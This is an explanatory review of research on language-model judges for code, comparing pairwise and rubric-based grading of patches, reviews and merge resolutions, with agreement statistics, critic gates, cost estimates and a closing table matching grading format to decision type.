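*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on BigCodeReward, a collection of coding requests, each with two programs and a record of which one people preferred. The requests cover web pages, games, diagrams and scientific calculations. The main judge was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which can read screenshots of a program's output as well as its code. Li and colleagues measured how often it matched the human choice (first program, second program or tie) on 3,785 pairs.

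A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular task. One criterion for a game might be that it responds to the keyboard. In the single-item version of rubric grading, the judge decides whether each program meets each criterion, and the program with the higher weighted total wins. In the pairwise version, the judge says which program does better on each criterion, and a final call weighs these verdicts.

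| How the judge decided | Match with human choice (%) |
|---|---|
| Yes/no on each criterion for each program, then totals | 47.5–55.0 |
| Yes/no on each criterion, then a final choice by the judge | 50.3–53.3 |
| One overall comparison, no rubric | 60.4 |
| Comparison on each criterion, then a final choice | 61.8 |
| One overall comparison, with guidance on human preferences | 64.4 |
| Full method | 66.3 |

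The ranges cover different ways of writing the criteria and weighting the answers. People preferred the first program in 45.0% of pairs, so the weakest rubric scores matched their preferences only slightly more often than always answering "first" would.

Judging the same kind of criteria by comparison raised the best result from 55.0% to 61.8%. The judge also made a final choice, which replaced the totals. But a final choice did not help when the criteria had yes/no answers, so most of the gain probably came from the comparisons.

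The rubric itself added little. Comparing programs criterion by criterion matched people on only about 53 more pairs than one overall comparison did, a difference that could be chance. The guidance helped more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it after reading a separate fifth of the data, summarising what people seemed to care about that the judge had missed or overrated. Adding the guidance to a single overall comparison produced four of the full method's six points of improvement.

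The full method also splits tied criteria into finer ones and discards any criterion verdict that changes when the programs swap places. Before this filter, the judge favoured the first program on 44.4% of criteria and the second on 31.5%. Afterwards the shares were 40.3% and 42.0%.

The same pattern appeared on WebDevJudge, a collection of web-development tasks. Yes/no rubrics agreed with human judgments 61.1% of the time, a single overall comparison 65.0%, and the pairwise rubric method without guidance 68.0%.

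A judge can match the human choice without understanding the code. One request in BigCodeReward was for a program that displays Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell in a row turns on or off depending on its own state and its neighbours'. The overall comparison chose the simpler of two programs, while the full method chose the other, citing its colours and its handling of cells at the edge of the row.

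Li and colleagues present this as an example of how the rubric helps. But the simpler program, as they print it, gets three of Rule 30's eight cases wrong, so it would draw a single diagonal line instead of an irregular triangle. The reasons they report don't include this error, so the full method apparently missed the main fault in the simpler program, even though it picked the better program.

### Why preference labels favour comparison

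These results can't show that comparison is better for every purpose, because the human labels are also comparisons. A judge that compares two programs does the same task as the human reviewers, while one that scores them separately has to derive a choice from two totals. For example, two games that both respond to the keyboard each get a yes, even if one responds more smoothly. People called only 11.6% of the pairs ties, so equal totals will usually be counted as errors.

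Shared biases can also raise agreement in comparative grading. If people who see two programs side by side prefer the more colourful one, a judge with the same preference will agree with them more often, whether or not that program is better.

A judge that only picks the better of two programs cannot reproduce verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" on single programs. The grading format should therefore match the decision that a developer wants to predict.

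Even when the labels are preferences, comparing is not always much better than scoring. In tests by Mittal and colleagues, GPT-5 compared code completions and matched developers' choices about 61% of the time, with half credit for verdicts that changed with the order of the completions. This was no better than the small scoring model GRM-Gemma-2B, though GPT-5 was about seven points ahead of it on edits and on chat answers.

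People don't fully agree on these choices either. Mittal and colleagues had annotators judge 30 examples of each task. The annotators' majority matched the original developer on 83% of completions, 67% of edits and 70% of chat answers, with margins of error of 13 to 17 points. A judge that matches the developer's choice between chat answers 60% of the time may therefore be closer to human performance than it seems.

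Judges also tended to prefer longer explanations in chat answers, while developers preferred shorter ones. When choosing between completions, judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the code worked and less to whether it was clear.

### Measuring agreement on whether a patch is valid

Simple agreement can be misleading for yes/no verdicts. If reviewers accept 90 of 100 patches, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time without telling any patches apart. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

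κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave the same number of yes verdicts but assigned them at random. For the judge that accepts everything, expected agreement is also 90%, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. Fleiss's kappa is a related measure for more than two raters.

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) first measured how well people agreed with each other. Three people rated 52 patches for five bugs at Google. The bugs were found by sanitizers, tools that detect faults such as memory errors while a program runs, and every patch made the failing test pass. Before rating, each person wrote a rubric for each bug, using the bug report and the actual fix.

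Agreement among the three raters was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.31. They disagreed about the cause of the bug, whether unnecessary changes were acceptable, and how much qualities other than correctness should count. When a rater judged the same patches again using someone else's rubric, the two sets of verdicts agreed with a κ of only 0.35 to 0.49. Two raters who used the same rubric agreed much more, with a κ of 0.53 to 0.84. Differences between the rubrics therefore explained much of the disagreement.

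### How a shared rubric guides the judge

Shi and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric for each of 50 bugs from the bug's description and actual fix. Each rubric states the cause, lists what a valid patch must do, and gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. For example, the rubric for a variable that never receives a starting value requires a patch to set the right value in the class definition, not just work around the problem in the test.

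One developer edited each draft rubric, and another checked the edits. The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, with a median change of 14% of the draft's length. They mostly deleted text. In 31 rubrics they removed needless requirements, such as a rule that code changes must be minimal. In 10 they loosened requirements that fitted the original fix so closely that they would have excluded other valid solutions.

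Gemini then used the edited rubrics to judge 115 patches for 48 of the bugs. Every patch had passed the test that exposed its bug. Three human raters used the same rubrics and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus.

| Human consensus | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Valid (44) | 41 | 3 |
| Invalid (71) | 22 | 49 |

The judge agreed with the consensus on 90 patches, or 78%. Expected agreement was 49%, so

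κ = (0.78 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.57

The judge accepted 22 invalid patches, including 14 on which the human raters had initially disagreed. The raters had disagreed on 34 patches in all and eventually found 25 of them invalid, so the judge accepted 56% of the invalid patches in this group. Where the raters had agreed from the start, it accepted 8 of 46 invalid patches, or 17%, and κ rose to 0.75.

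Many of the judge's 14 acceptances were probably real mistakes rather than reasonable differences of opinion, although Shi and colleagues suggest that many of its mistakes concern patches whose validity is controversial. Only two of the 34 disputes were about whether the code worked correctly. In 15, a rater had overlooked a requirement in the rubric, which discussion could correct.

The table shows how the judge did with other kinds of guidance. The counts follow from the rates that Shi and colleagues report.

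| Guidance given to the judge | Valid patches accepted, of 44 | Invalid patches accepted, of 71 | κ | Critic edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited rubric | 41 | 22 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Draft rubric, unedited | 29 | 19 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Draft rubric without the template | 36 | 35 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Actual fix, no rubric | 37 | 29 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Editing the rubrics mainly led the judge to reject fewer valid patches. The judge accepted 12 more valid patches with the edited rubrics than with the drafts, but also three more invalid ones.

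An edited rubric takes two developers' time for each bug and requires an existing fix. That is reasonable for a benchmark, where one rubric can be used to grade hundreds of patches, but a project reviewing a new pull request usually has no fix yet. The study also tests agreement under favourable conditions, because the judge and the raters used the same rubrics, which members of the research team had edited. It shows that a judge can often apply a written standard as people do, but not that maintainers would choose the same standard.

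Shi and colleagues had up to three patches for each bug but used only yes/no verdicts. They did not ask the judge or the raters to compare patches.

### Similar agreement can hide opposite errors

Two judges with the same κ can make very different mistakes. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (Shen, 2026) studied conflicts that arise when two developers change the same part of a file in different ways. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw a proposed resolution alongside the developer's own and decided whether the proposal was acceptable. Shen checked the judge's verdicts against human labels on 292 resolutions produced by older merging tools. The judge's κ is calculated from Shen's reported counts.

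| | Shi and colleagues: patches | Shen: merge conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 78% | 78% |
| κ | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Bad candidates accepted | 22 of 71 | 0 of 111 |
| Good candidates rejected | 3 of 44 | 64 of 181 |

Shen's judge would be safer for deciding what to merge without further review, since it accepted nothing that people had rejected. The judge used by Shi and colleagues would be better for filtering out bad patches before human review, because 49 of the 52 patches it rejected were invalid. Neither κ nor simple agreement shows this difference.

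The judge's perfect record did not extend to resolutions by language models. When Shen used the judge on these, five did not parse as Java or declared something twice, and the judge accepted four of the five. The human labels covered only the output of older tools, so they could not show how the judge would handle mistakes by language models. Anyone using a judge on a new coding agent has the same problem, because existing human labels do not cover that agent's output.

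Other studies of single verdicts also give the judge a known solution. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines up to five ways of scoring code. The judge may score the code directly, reconsider a first score, check whether the code does the same thing as a correct solution, predict whether the code would pass tests that the judge writes, or look for the properties that make the correct solution work. A selection step determines which of these to combine for each dataset.

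Zhou and colleagues report that the combined score agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, both for writing code and for repairing programs. When the judge checks code against a correct solution, it compares two pieces of code but can still give an absolute verdict, because the solution is known to be correct.

Companies also use single verdicts to filter patches before people see them. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an agent at Meta that repairs code when a test fails. A judge then discards patches that engineers would probably find unacceptable, for example because they rely on outdated libraries or make unwanted style changes. To check the judge, engineers classified 244 of the agent's patches as acceptable or unacceptable.

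### Learning from merged and abandoned changes

Human labels are expensive to collect, and labels for one agent may not suit the next. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon et al., 2026) instead adjusts a judge's prompt using outcomes that Meta already records, such as whether a change passed its tests or whether engineers merged or abandoned it. The judge gives a verdict on past changes, and another model examines each disagreement with the recorded outcome and proposes edits to the prompt. Each new reason to reject must come with a new reason to accept, so that the judge doesn't become steadily stricter. This repeats for up to five rounds, and a separate set of changes determines which version of the prompt to keep.

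Shahidi and colleagues first tried this on changes with hidden tests, using Scott's pi (π) to measure agreement. Unlike κ, π bases expected agreement on the combined share of yes verdicts from both sides. The test set had 85 patches, 13 of which failed. A judge that accepted everything would agree with 85% of the outcomes but have a π of −0.08.

Adjusting the prompt raised π from 0.36 to 0.60. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 89% to 95% for working patches and fell from 50% to 36% for failing ones, so the critic edge rose from about 0.20 to 0.30. In this test, the judge could compare each patch with the change that engineers had merged.

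Without that reference, the judge at first accepted everything. After adjustment, it caught 5 of 13 failures in a validation set. Shahidi and colleagues then gave another model the patches and their outcomes and asked it to explain each result. That model could not explain 12 of the 13 failures from the patch.

Engineers couldn't reliably tell the failing patches from the working ones either. Two teams reviewed 56 patches, 36 of which had failed the hidden tests, spending about five minutes on each. They saw only the title, summary and patch. Together, they called 54% of the failing patches and 53% of the working ones correct, and marked many of the others as undecidable.

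A judge could therefore agree closely with these engineers and still fail to identify which patches pass. The engineers had far less information than a maintainer who knows the project and can run the code. Even so, the result suggests that a judge often needs more evidence than the patch itself, and neither grading format can supply that evidence.

Shahidi and colleagues next used the outcomes of changes written by an agent that makes code run faster. Abandonment is a noisy sign of poor quality. Reviewers explained why 57 changes were abandoned, and only 27 of these explanations cited a problem visible in the change. The others mentioned duplicates, changes that newer work had replaced, or a bot that closes old submissions.

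To reduce this noise, the model that is given the outcomes removes a training example if nothing in the change explains why engineers merged or abandoned it. It removed 60% of changes that engineers had abandoned after review, but only 5.5% of merged ones. As a check, Shahidi and colleagues reversed a random quarter of the training labels. The model removed 13 of the 24 merged changes falsely labeled as abandoned, compared with 16 of the 73 that engineers had actually abandoned. This lowered the share of wrong labels from 25% to 20%.

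The next table compares the old judge with the adjusted one. The second row covers 17 of the 43 changes in the first. The other 26 were used to choose which version of the prompt to keep, so the 17 are a fairer test.

| Changes | Merged changes accepted: old; adjusted | Abandoned changes accepted: old; adjusted | Critic edge: old; adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 current | 12 of 20; 18 of 20 | 12 of 23; 11 of 23 | 0.04; 0.21 |
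| 17 not used to choose the prompt | 6 of 8; 8 of 8 | 5 of 9; 4 of 9 | 0.10; 0.28 |
| 16 from earlier workflows | 6 of 8; 5 of 8 | 2 of 8; 5 of 8 | 0.25; 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came from accepting more of the changes that engineers merged. The adjusted judge still accepted nearly half of the abandoned changes, although engineers may have dropped some good ones for other reasons. It could also no longer distinguish merged changes from abandoned ones in the older workflows, which Shahidi and colleagues had used to tune the previous judge. The samples are very small, but the results suggest that a project would have to recheck its judge whenever its coding agent changes.

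*AutoRefine* comes closer than most studies to checking a judge against real merge decisions, but it only uses verdicts on one change at a time. Researchers could use the same records to pair merged changes with abandoned ones and test whether comparative grading matches those decisions more closely.

### Grading the comments in a review

A judge can also grade the text of a code review. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, collected 350 pull requests, mostly in Python, along with the comments that human reviewers had written. Eight language models reviewed a sample of 100. Another model, GPT-5.2, then compared each of their comments with the human ones and gave it one of three labels:

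- **Confirmed:** it identifies the same problem as a human comment, in the same area of code, and calls for the same kind of change.
- **Plausible:** it is factually correct, but no human reviewer mentioned the problem.
- **Fabricated:** it makes a false claim or refers to code that the reviewing model did not see.

Each human comment can match only one comment by the model, so a review gains nothing by making the same point twice. A review earns a higher final score by finding more of the problems that the human reviewers identified and by making precise, usable comments. It loses points for fabrication and repetition, and if more than 70% of its comments are merely plausible.

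Given only the changed lines and a summary, the best models found about 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. All eight models scored lower when Kumar added surrounding code and test details, even though the prompt was only slightly longer. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better.

Kumar checked the judge on 30 comments, ten with each label, by applying the same written definitions without seeing its verdicts. The labels agreed on 25 of the 30. With ten comments in each category, expected agreement is one third, so

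κ = (0.83 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.75

With such a small sample, the true κ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Kumar also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 127 comments from ten pull requests, and it agreed with GPT-5.2 on 79% of them (κ = 0.62). This shows the results don't depend entirely on one judge, but two models can make the same mistake.

Sampling equal numbers of comments from each label also makes missed matches hard to measure. Suppose a judge labels 20 comments as confirmed and 50 as plausible. If a tenth of the plausible comments match a human comment, the judge has missed five matches, and the true number is 25 instead of 20. A sample of ten plausible comments would contain only one missed match on average, and might contain none.

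The answer key is also incomplete, because human reviewers don't notice every problem. A model that finds a serious bug they missed gets a "plausible" label and no credit for detection. Every pull request in the collection was eventually merged, so the benchmark can't show whether a review would help a maintainer reject a bad patch. Kumar did not measure how many of the problems a second human reviewer would find, or whether developers prefer the reviews with higher scores.

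*ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes GitHub's own benchmark as combining representative GitHub pull requests, correct answers from several sources and calibrated evaluation. This broader answer key could give credit for finding valid problems that the original reviewers missed, although it can still be incomplete.

No published test seems to have a judge compare two reviews of the same pull request. Direct comparison might separate reviewers whose absolute scores are too close to rank with confidence, such as the top four models in Kumar's benchmark, which scored between 0.147 and 0.153. It also wouldn't need a complete answer key, since the judge could consider a valid point that no human had raised. But the judge might favour the longer or more confident review, as judges often do when they compare chatbot answers.

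### The missing test with maintainers

The largest gap in this research is that no published study appears to have had maintainers compare two patches for the same issue and then tested whether judges agree with them. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed patches one at a time. The developers in Mittal and colleagues' data chose between two pieces of code, but these were suggestions for their own work, not contributions to a shared project.

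There is also little evidence on whether a judge's comparisons match merge decisions. The closest example is Qi and colleagues' test on 40 pairs of merged and rejected patches, which did not include scoring.

In a direct test, maintainers would review two patches for each issue and say which they prefer and whether they would merge each one. Language model judges would answer the same questions, some by scoring each patch and others by comparing the two. This would show which format better predicts the maintainers' preferences, and whether they would usually merge the patch they prefer.

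Such a study would need about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy, assuming that exactly one of the two formats is right on a quarter of the pairs. He and colleagues note that the software engineering datasets used to compare judges with people often contain only a few hundred samples. With 300 pairs, a study could reliably detect only a difference of about eight points or more.

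## What is gained by combining the two, and at what cost?

When both patches in a comparison are broken, the judge either declares a tie or picks one of them, and the developer can't tell from either result that both should be rejected. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) describes a system with this limitation. The system produces two patches for each issue. If they differ, an agent called the steward compares them in random order, using the current code and the reasons behind past changes to the project, and must submit one of them.

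The usual remedy is to combine the formats, with critics removing the weakest patches before the rest compete in pairs. In principle, this selects the best patch from those the critics judged good enough.

### How much a critic gate adds

Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested such a gate on their eight GPT-5.4 nano patches per task. Critics voted five times on each patch, and the comparator voted five times on each pair of patches that passed. The table shows the results as they raised the number of yes votes a patch needed to enter the tournament.

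| Yes votes required, of 5 | Tasks resolved, of 500 | Resolve rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gate) | 379 | 75.8 |
| 1 or 2 | 382 | 76.4 |
| 3 or 4 | 381 | 76.2 |
| 5 | 380 | 76.0 |

The best gate gained 0.6 points, or three tasks. Even if no other task's outcome changed, all three would change in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The effect appears even smaller in a separate cost analysis of the same pool, where adding five critics raised the resolve rate from 76.16% to 76.36% with three votes per pair and lowered it from 76.19% to 76.13% with five votes.

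This gate doesn't set a minimum standard either, because the system still submits a patch when none clears it.

### Why a strict gate loses working patches

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often a gate followed by a round-robin fails. It applies to the strictest kind of gate, which drops a patch as soon as one critic call rejects it:

P(failure) ≤ P(no working patch in the pool) + mγ + k²(1 − β)^m × e^(−2rσ²)

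Here k is the number of patches, m is the number of critic calls per patch, and r is the number of votes per pair. A critic call rejects a working patch with probability γ and a broken one with probability β, and σ is the comparator edge. The last term bounds the chance that a broken patch passes the critics and then does not lose to a working one. This term shrinks as m grows, but mγ grows because each extra call could reject a working patch.

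The two terms trade off for the MATH judge, which had γ = 0.06, β = 0.69 and σ = 0.40. With eight candidates and 15 independent votes per pair, the terms add up to 0.22 for one critic call, 0.17 for two and 0.30 for five. Two calls are therefore best, and almost all of the 0.30 at five calls comes from rejecting good answers.

The Qwen3.6-27B critic rejected 6% of working patches and 4% of broken ones. If its votes were independent, a gate requiring five yes votes out of five would discard 27% of working patches and 18% of broken ones. The unanimous gate did little harm on the GPT-5.4 nano pool, probably because most tasks there had several working patches and only one had to pass.

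### Refusing the winner

A system can enforce a minimum standard only if it is allowed to submit no patch. One design would hold the tournament first and then have critics check only the winner, which takes five critic calls per task instead of about 38. Nobody seems to have tested this on patches, but measured error rates give an idea of how well it would work.

Li tested three language models as judges on patches from 35 submissions that used mini-SWE-agent, covering 250 issues. The judges saw the issue and the patch but not the rest of the code. The median share of broken patches they accepted was 66% for GPT-5 mini, 66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 40% for GPT-6 Sol. They rejected 13%, 10% and 22% of working patches, respectively.

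The next table applies those rates to the 500 patches that comparison alone chose from the GPT-5.4 nano pool.

| Final check | Working patches submitted, of 379 | Broken patches submitted, of 121 | Share of submitted patches that work (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 379 | 121 | 76 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 356 | 116 | 75 |
| GPT-5 mini | 329 | 80 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 343 | 79 | 81 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 295 | 48 | 86 |

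With GPT-6 Sol's rates, the check would block 73 broken patches and 84 working ones. That is worthwhile only if a broken patch does somewhat more harm than a working patch does good, which may be true when a maintainer has to review everything. The real figures would probably be worse, because a broken patch that has won a tournament is likely to look more convincing than most. Some of the patches that fail the tests may be acceptable, though. Li gave another model, GPT-5.5, the maintainers' own fix for reference and had it examine failed patches that most of the judges had accepted. Its verdict contradicted the test result for 23% of them.

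*Abstain and Validate* (2025) tests two refusal policies on Google's own code. One skips bugs that Google's repair agent will probably fail to fix, and the other rejects weak patches before a person sees them. On 174 bugs reported by people, skipping bugs raised the success rate by up to 13 percentage points, rejecting patches by up to 15, and using both by up to 39. These rates cover only the bugs and patches that remain, so they don't measure how many good fixes the policies discarded.

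### What repository access adds

A gate can't catch a fault that the judge misses in both formats, but giving the judge more information might reveal it. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave the Qwen3.6-27B judge access to the project's code, its comparator edge rose from 0.04 to 0.09, and its choices from the same pool resolved 13 more tasks (69.6% instead of 67.0%).

The 13-task gain is about four times the gain from the gate and twice the gain from replacing a knockout with a round-robin, but smaller than the five points that Singh and colleagues gained by switching from scoring to comparison. This ranking is rough because the tests all used different pools or judges. The 13-task gain would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if access changed the outcome on no more than about 37 tasks.

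The reported oracle-gap recovery rose from 24% to 40%, but those figures imply that a single patch resolves about 63% of tasks. In the four-pool test, this model's patches resolved 66.4% on average. Measured from that average, recovery would rise from 5% to 25%.

Access to the code can help single-item scoring too. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, trained a judge that investigates a project before scoring a patch. The judge first writes a few questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it could break. For each question, a separate agent searches the code with read-only tools and reports what it finds.

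In one example, a patch for the colour of a Matplotlib axis label passed the tests but looked quite different from the original fix. An earlier trained judge gave it 0.035 out of 1. The new judge gave it 0.996 after its agents confirmed that the patch covered both axes.

Across 500 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, a working patch outscored a broken one 78.3% of the time when the judge used no questions, 81.0% with four questions and 80.3% with eight. The best gain, 2.7 percentage points, is modest and could partly be chance. The judge also had access to the original fix, which a maintainer reviewing a new pull request doesn't have.

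*Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) avoids the need for tests by reconstructing the issue that a single patch would solve. A mismatch with the actual issue would be a reason to reject the patch, even with no other patch to compare it with.

### Evidence from running the code

A judge that reads more code still has to predict what the code will do, and even seeing the tests may not make this easy. Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, showed Claude 3 Opus a patch and one hidden test at a time, and asked whether the test would pass. The model was right for 84.8% of tests, but about 85% of the tests passed, so answering "pass" every time would have done about as well. Newer models may predict better. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) reports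 strong results for judges that can explore the project and see both the tests and the original fix, but notes that such tests are often unavailable.

ExPairT-LLM runs two programs on the same input, so it observes their outputs instead of predicting them. If two programs for the same task give different outputs, at least one of them has a bug, as *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains. In *BACE* (2026), a language model studies the tests that both programs pass and writes a script to generate inputs on which the programs might differ. The system then runs both programs on these inputs and records each output as a possible correct answer.

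This technique finds nothing when both programs have the same fault, and when their outputs differ, a judge still has to decide which is right.

For whole projects, the closest tool is *DiffTestGen* (2026), which writes tests to expose how a change alters a Python program's behaviour. It found a difference between the old and new code in 78.2% of pull requests. *LatentSift* (2026) describes an earlier system, CodeMonkeys, that selects SWE-bench patches using generated tests and a language model. No published experiment seems to measure how much running code adds to a pairwise judge when the pool of patches stays fixed.

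### What judging costs

Sunkaraneni and colleagues estimated the cost of each selection method on the GPT-5.4 nano pool from the number of tokens it used. Writing the eight patches cost about $0.90 per task.

| Selection method | Judging cost per task | Total cost per task | Resolve rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch | $0.00 | $0.90 | 68.40 |
| Knockout, three votes per match | $0.05 | $0.95 | 75.20 |
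| Every pair, one vote | $0.07 | $0.97 | 75.48 |
| Every pair, three votes | $0.20 | $1.10 | 76.16 |
| Five critics, then every pair, three votes | $0.35 | $1.25 | 76.36 |
| Every pair, fifteen votes | $0.95 | $1.85 | 75.89 |

Choosing between patches with one vote per pair costs $35 over 500 tasks and resolves about 35 more tasks than choosing at random, or about $1 per extra task. Going from one vote to three costs much more, at about $20 per extra task, and adding critics to the three votes costs about $70 per extra task. Using fifteen votes per pair costs more than writing the patches and resolves slightly fewer tasks than using three.

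Most of the cost comes from generating the pool of patches. One patch costs about 11 cents, and eight patches judged with one vote per pair cost 86 cents more per task than a single unjudged patch, or about $12 for each extra task resolved. Enlarging the pool further would be a poor use of money, since doubling it to 16 patches raised the oracle rate only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

Judging uses far fewer tokens than writing patches, because the agent writing them reads files and command output over many steps. The eight attempts together use about 15.5 million tokens per task, while five critic votes per patch and three comparator votes per pair use about 450,000, or 2.8% of the total. Judging still accounts for 28% of the cost, because judges produce about 40% of all the text the models write, and written tokens usually cost more than read ones.

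In mathematics the proportions are reversed. Writing eight solutions to a MATH problem takes about 7,000 tokens, while judging them takes about 331,000, or 98% of the total. The tokens used for judging could instead produce nearly 400 more solutions. Contest programs fall in between, with judging using 75% of the tokens.

A full round-robin also requires many more comparisons as the pool grows. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reduces the number by first arranging the candidates in a random ring and comparing neighbours, so that each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second. It then compares every candidate with only the few leaders from that round. With 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190.

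Gathering better evidence takes time as well as money. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that repository access made each judgment much slower. Zeng and colleagues' judge took about 180 seconds to investigate and score a patch, but the agent had already spent an average of 2,308 seconds on the attempt, so judging was only 7% of the total time.

### When an automatic check is better

Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, and a simple program can check whether a plan works. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B write five plans for each of 598 puzzles. The first plan was correct for 59.5% of them. Critics and comparisons raised this to 99.0%, and so did the checking program. Using critics and comparisons took 114 million tokens in total, compared with 18 million for writing the five plans and running the checker. Stopping at the first plan that passed the checker would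 have taken 6 million.

Checks on patches are rarely that complete, but a partial check can still be more useful than a weak judge. Suppose a test passes every working patch and fails a fraction q of broken ones. Given one working patch and one broken patch, the test identifies the working one with probability q, and otherwise the choice is random, so its edge over chance is q/2. A test that catches one broken patch in five has an edge of 0.10, about the same as the Qwen3.6-27B judge with repository access. Unlike a comparison, the test can also reject both patches.

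A developer should therefore run any existing tests before paying for a judge. Doing so will help less if the coding agent has already run the same tests and fixed what they found.

### Matching the format to the decision

Microsoft's *Grader Catalog* lists the judges for an agent-testing tool that uses the two formats separately. Single-item judges run during ordinary evaluation, and the pairwise judge runs only when a user compares two sets of results.

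According to Microsoft's *Grader* documentation, the pairwise judge usually receives a baseline as run A and a new version as run B, compares them in both orders, and returns a score from 0 to 1. The default pass mark is 0.5, described as "tie or better", but a score above 0.5 means that run A is better. With the baseline as run A, a clearly improved version would fail and a worse one would pass. A team that uses the score to approve releases therefore has to check which run a passing score indicates is better.

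If ties pass, quality can also fall a long way without a single failure, because each version may be only slightly worse than the last and the judge may call every pair a tie. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one as well would make such a decline easier to see.

Single verdicts can also misstate changes in quality, because a judge's error rates change with the agent. Li examined 20 pairs of successive agent versions. Moving Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a high-effort set-up lowered its test-based resolve rate by 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's a gain of 9.6. Across all pairs and judges, the measured change was off by an average of 3.8 points, which matters because half of the real changes were smaller than five points.

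Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old version made this much worse, raising the average error to 19.5 points. The standard correction is

estimated share working = (share accepted − F) / (T − F)

where T and F are the shares of working and broken patches that the judge accepts. If T is 90% and F is 66%, the correction divides by 0.24. Suppose the new version's broken patches merely look more convincing, so that the judge accepts 3% more patches overall. The corrected estimate then rises by 12.5 points with no real improvement.

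Li recommends checking both versions on the same random sample of tasks, using tests or human reviewers. With 80 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between versions was about 15 points wide. Adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by only 5%, so they are a weak substitute for checking more tasks.

| Decision | Suitable format | Evidence to add | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a pool | Pairwise comparison in both orders, with one to three votes per pair | Existing tests first, then repository access | Every patch in the pool may be broken |
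| Replacing an incumbent | Pairwise comparison, with ties keeping the incumbent and a required lead of several votes | Tests that the incumbent already passes | A mistaken verdict discards a working patch |
| Refusing a pull request | Single-item verdict, or a calibrated score with a minimum | Test results, and a minimum based on the project's own merge decisions | Convincing but broken patches get through |
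| Tracking quality over time | Single-item checks of each version on the same tasks, by tests or people | Pairwise comparison with a fixed older version | The judge's errors change with the agent |
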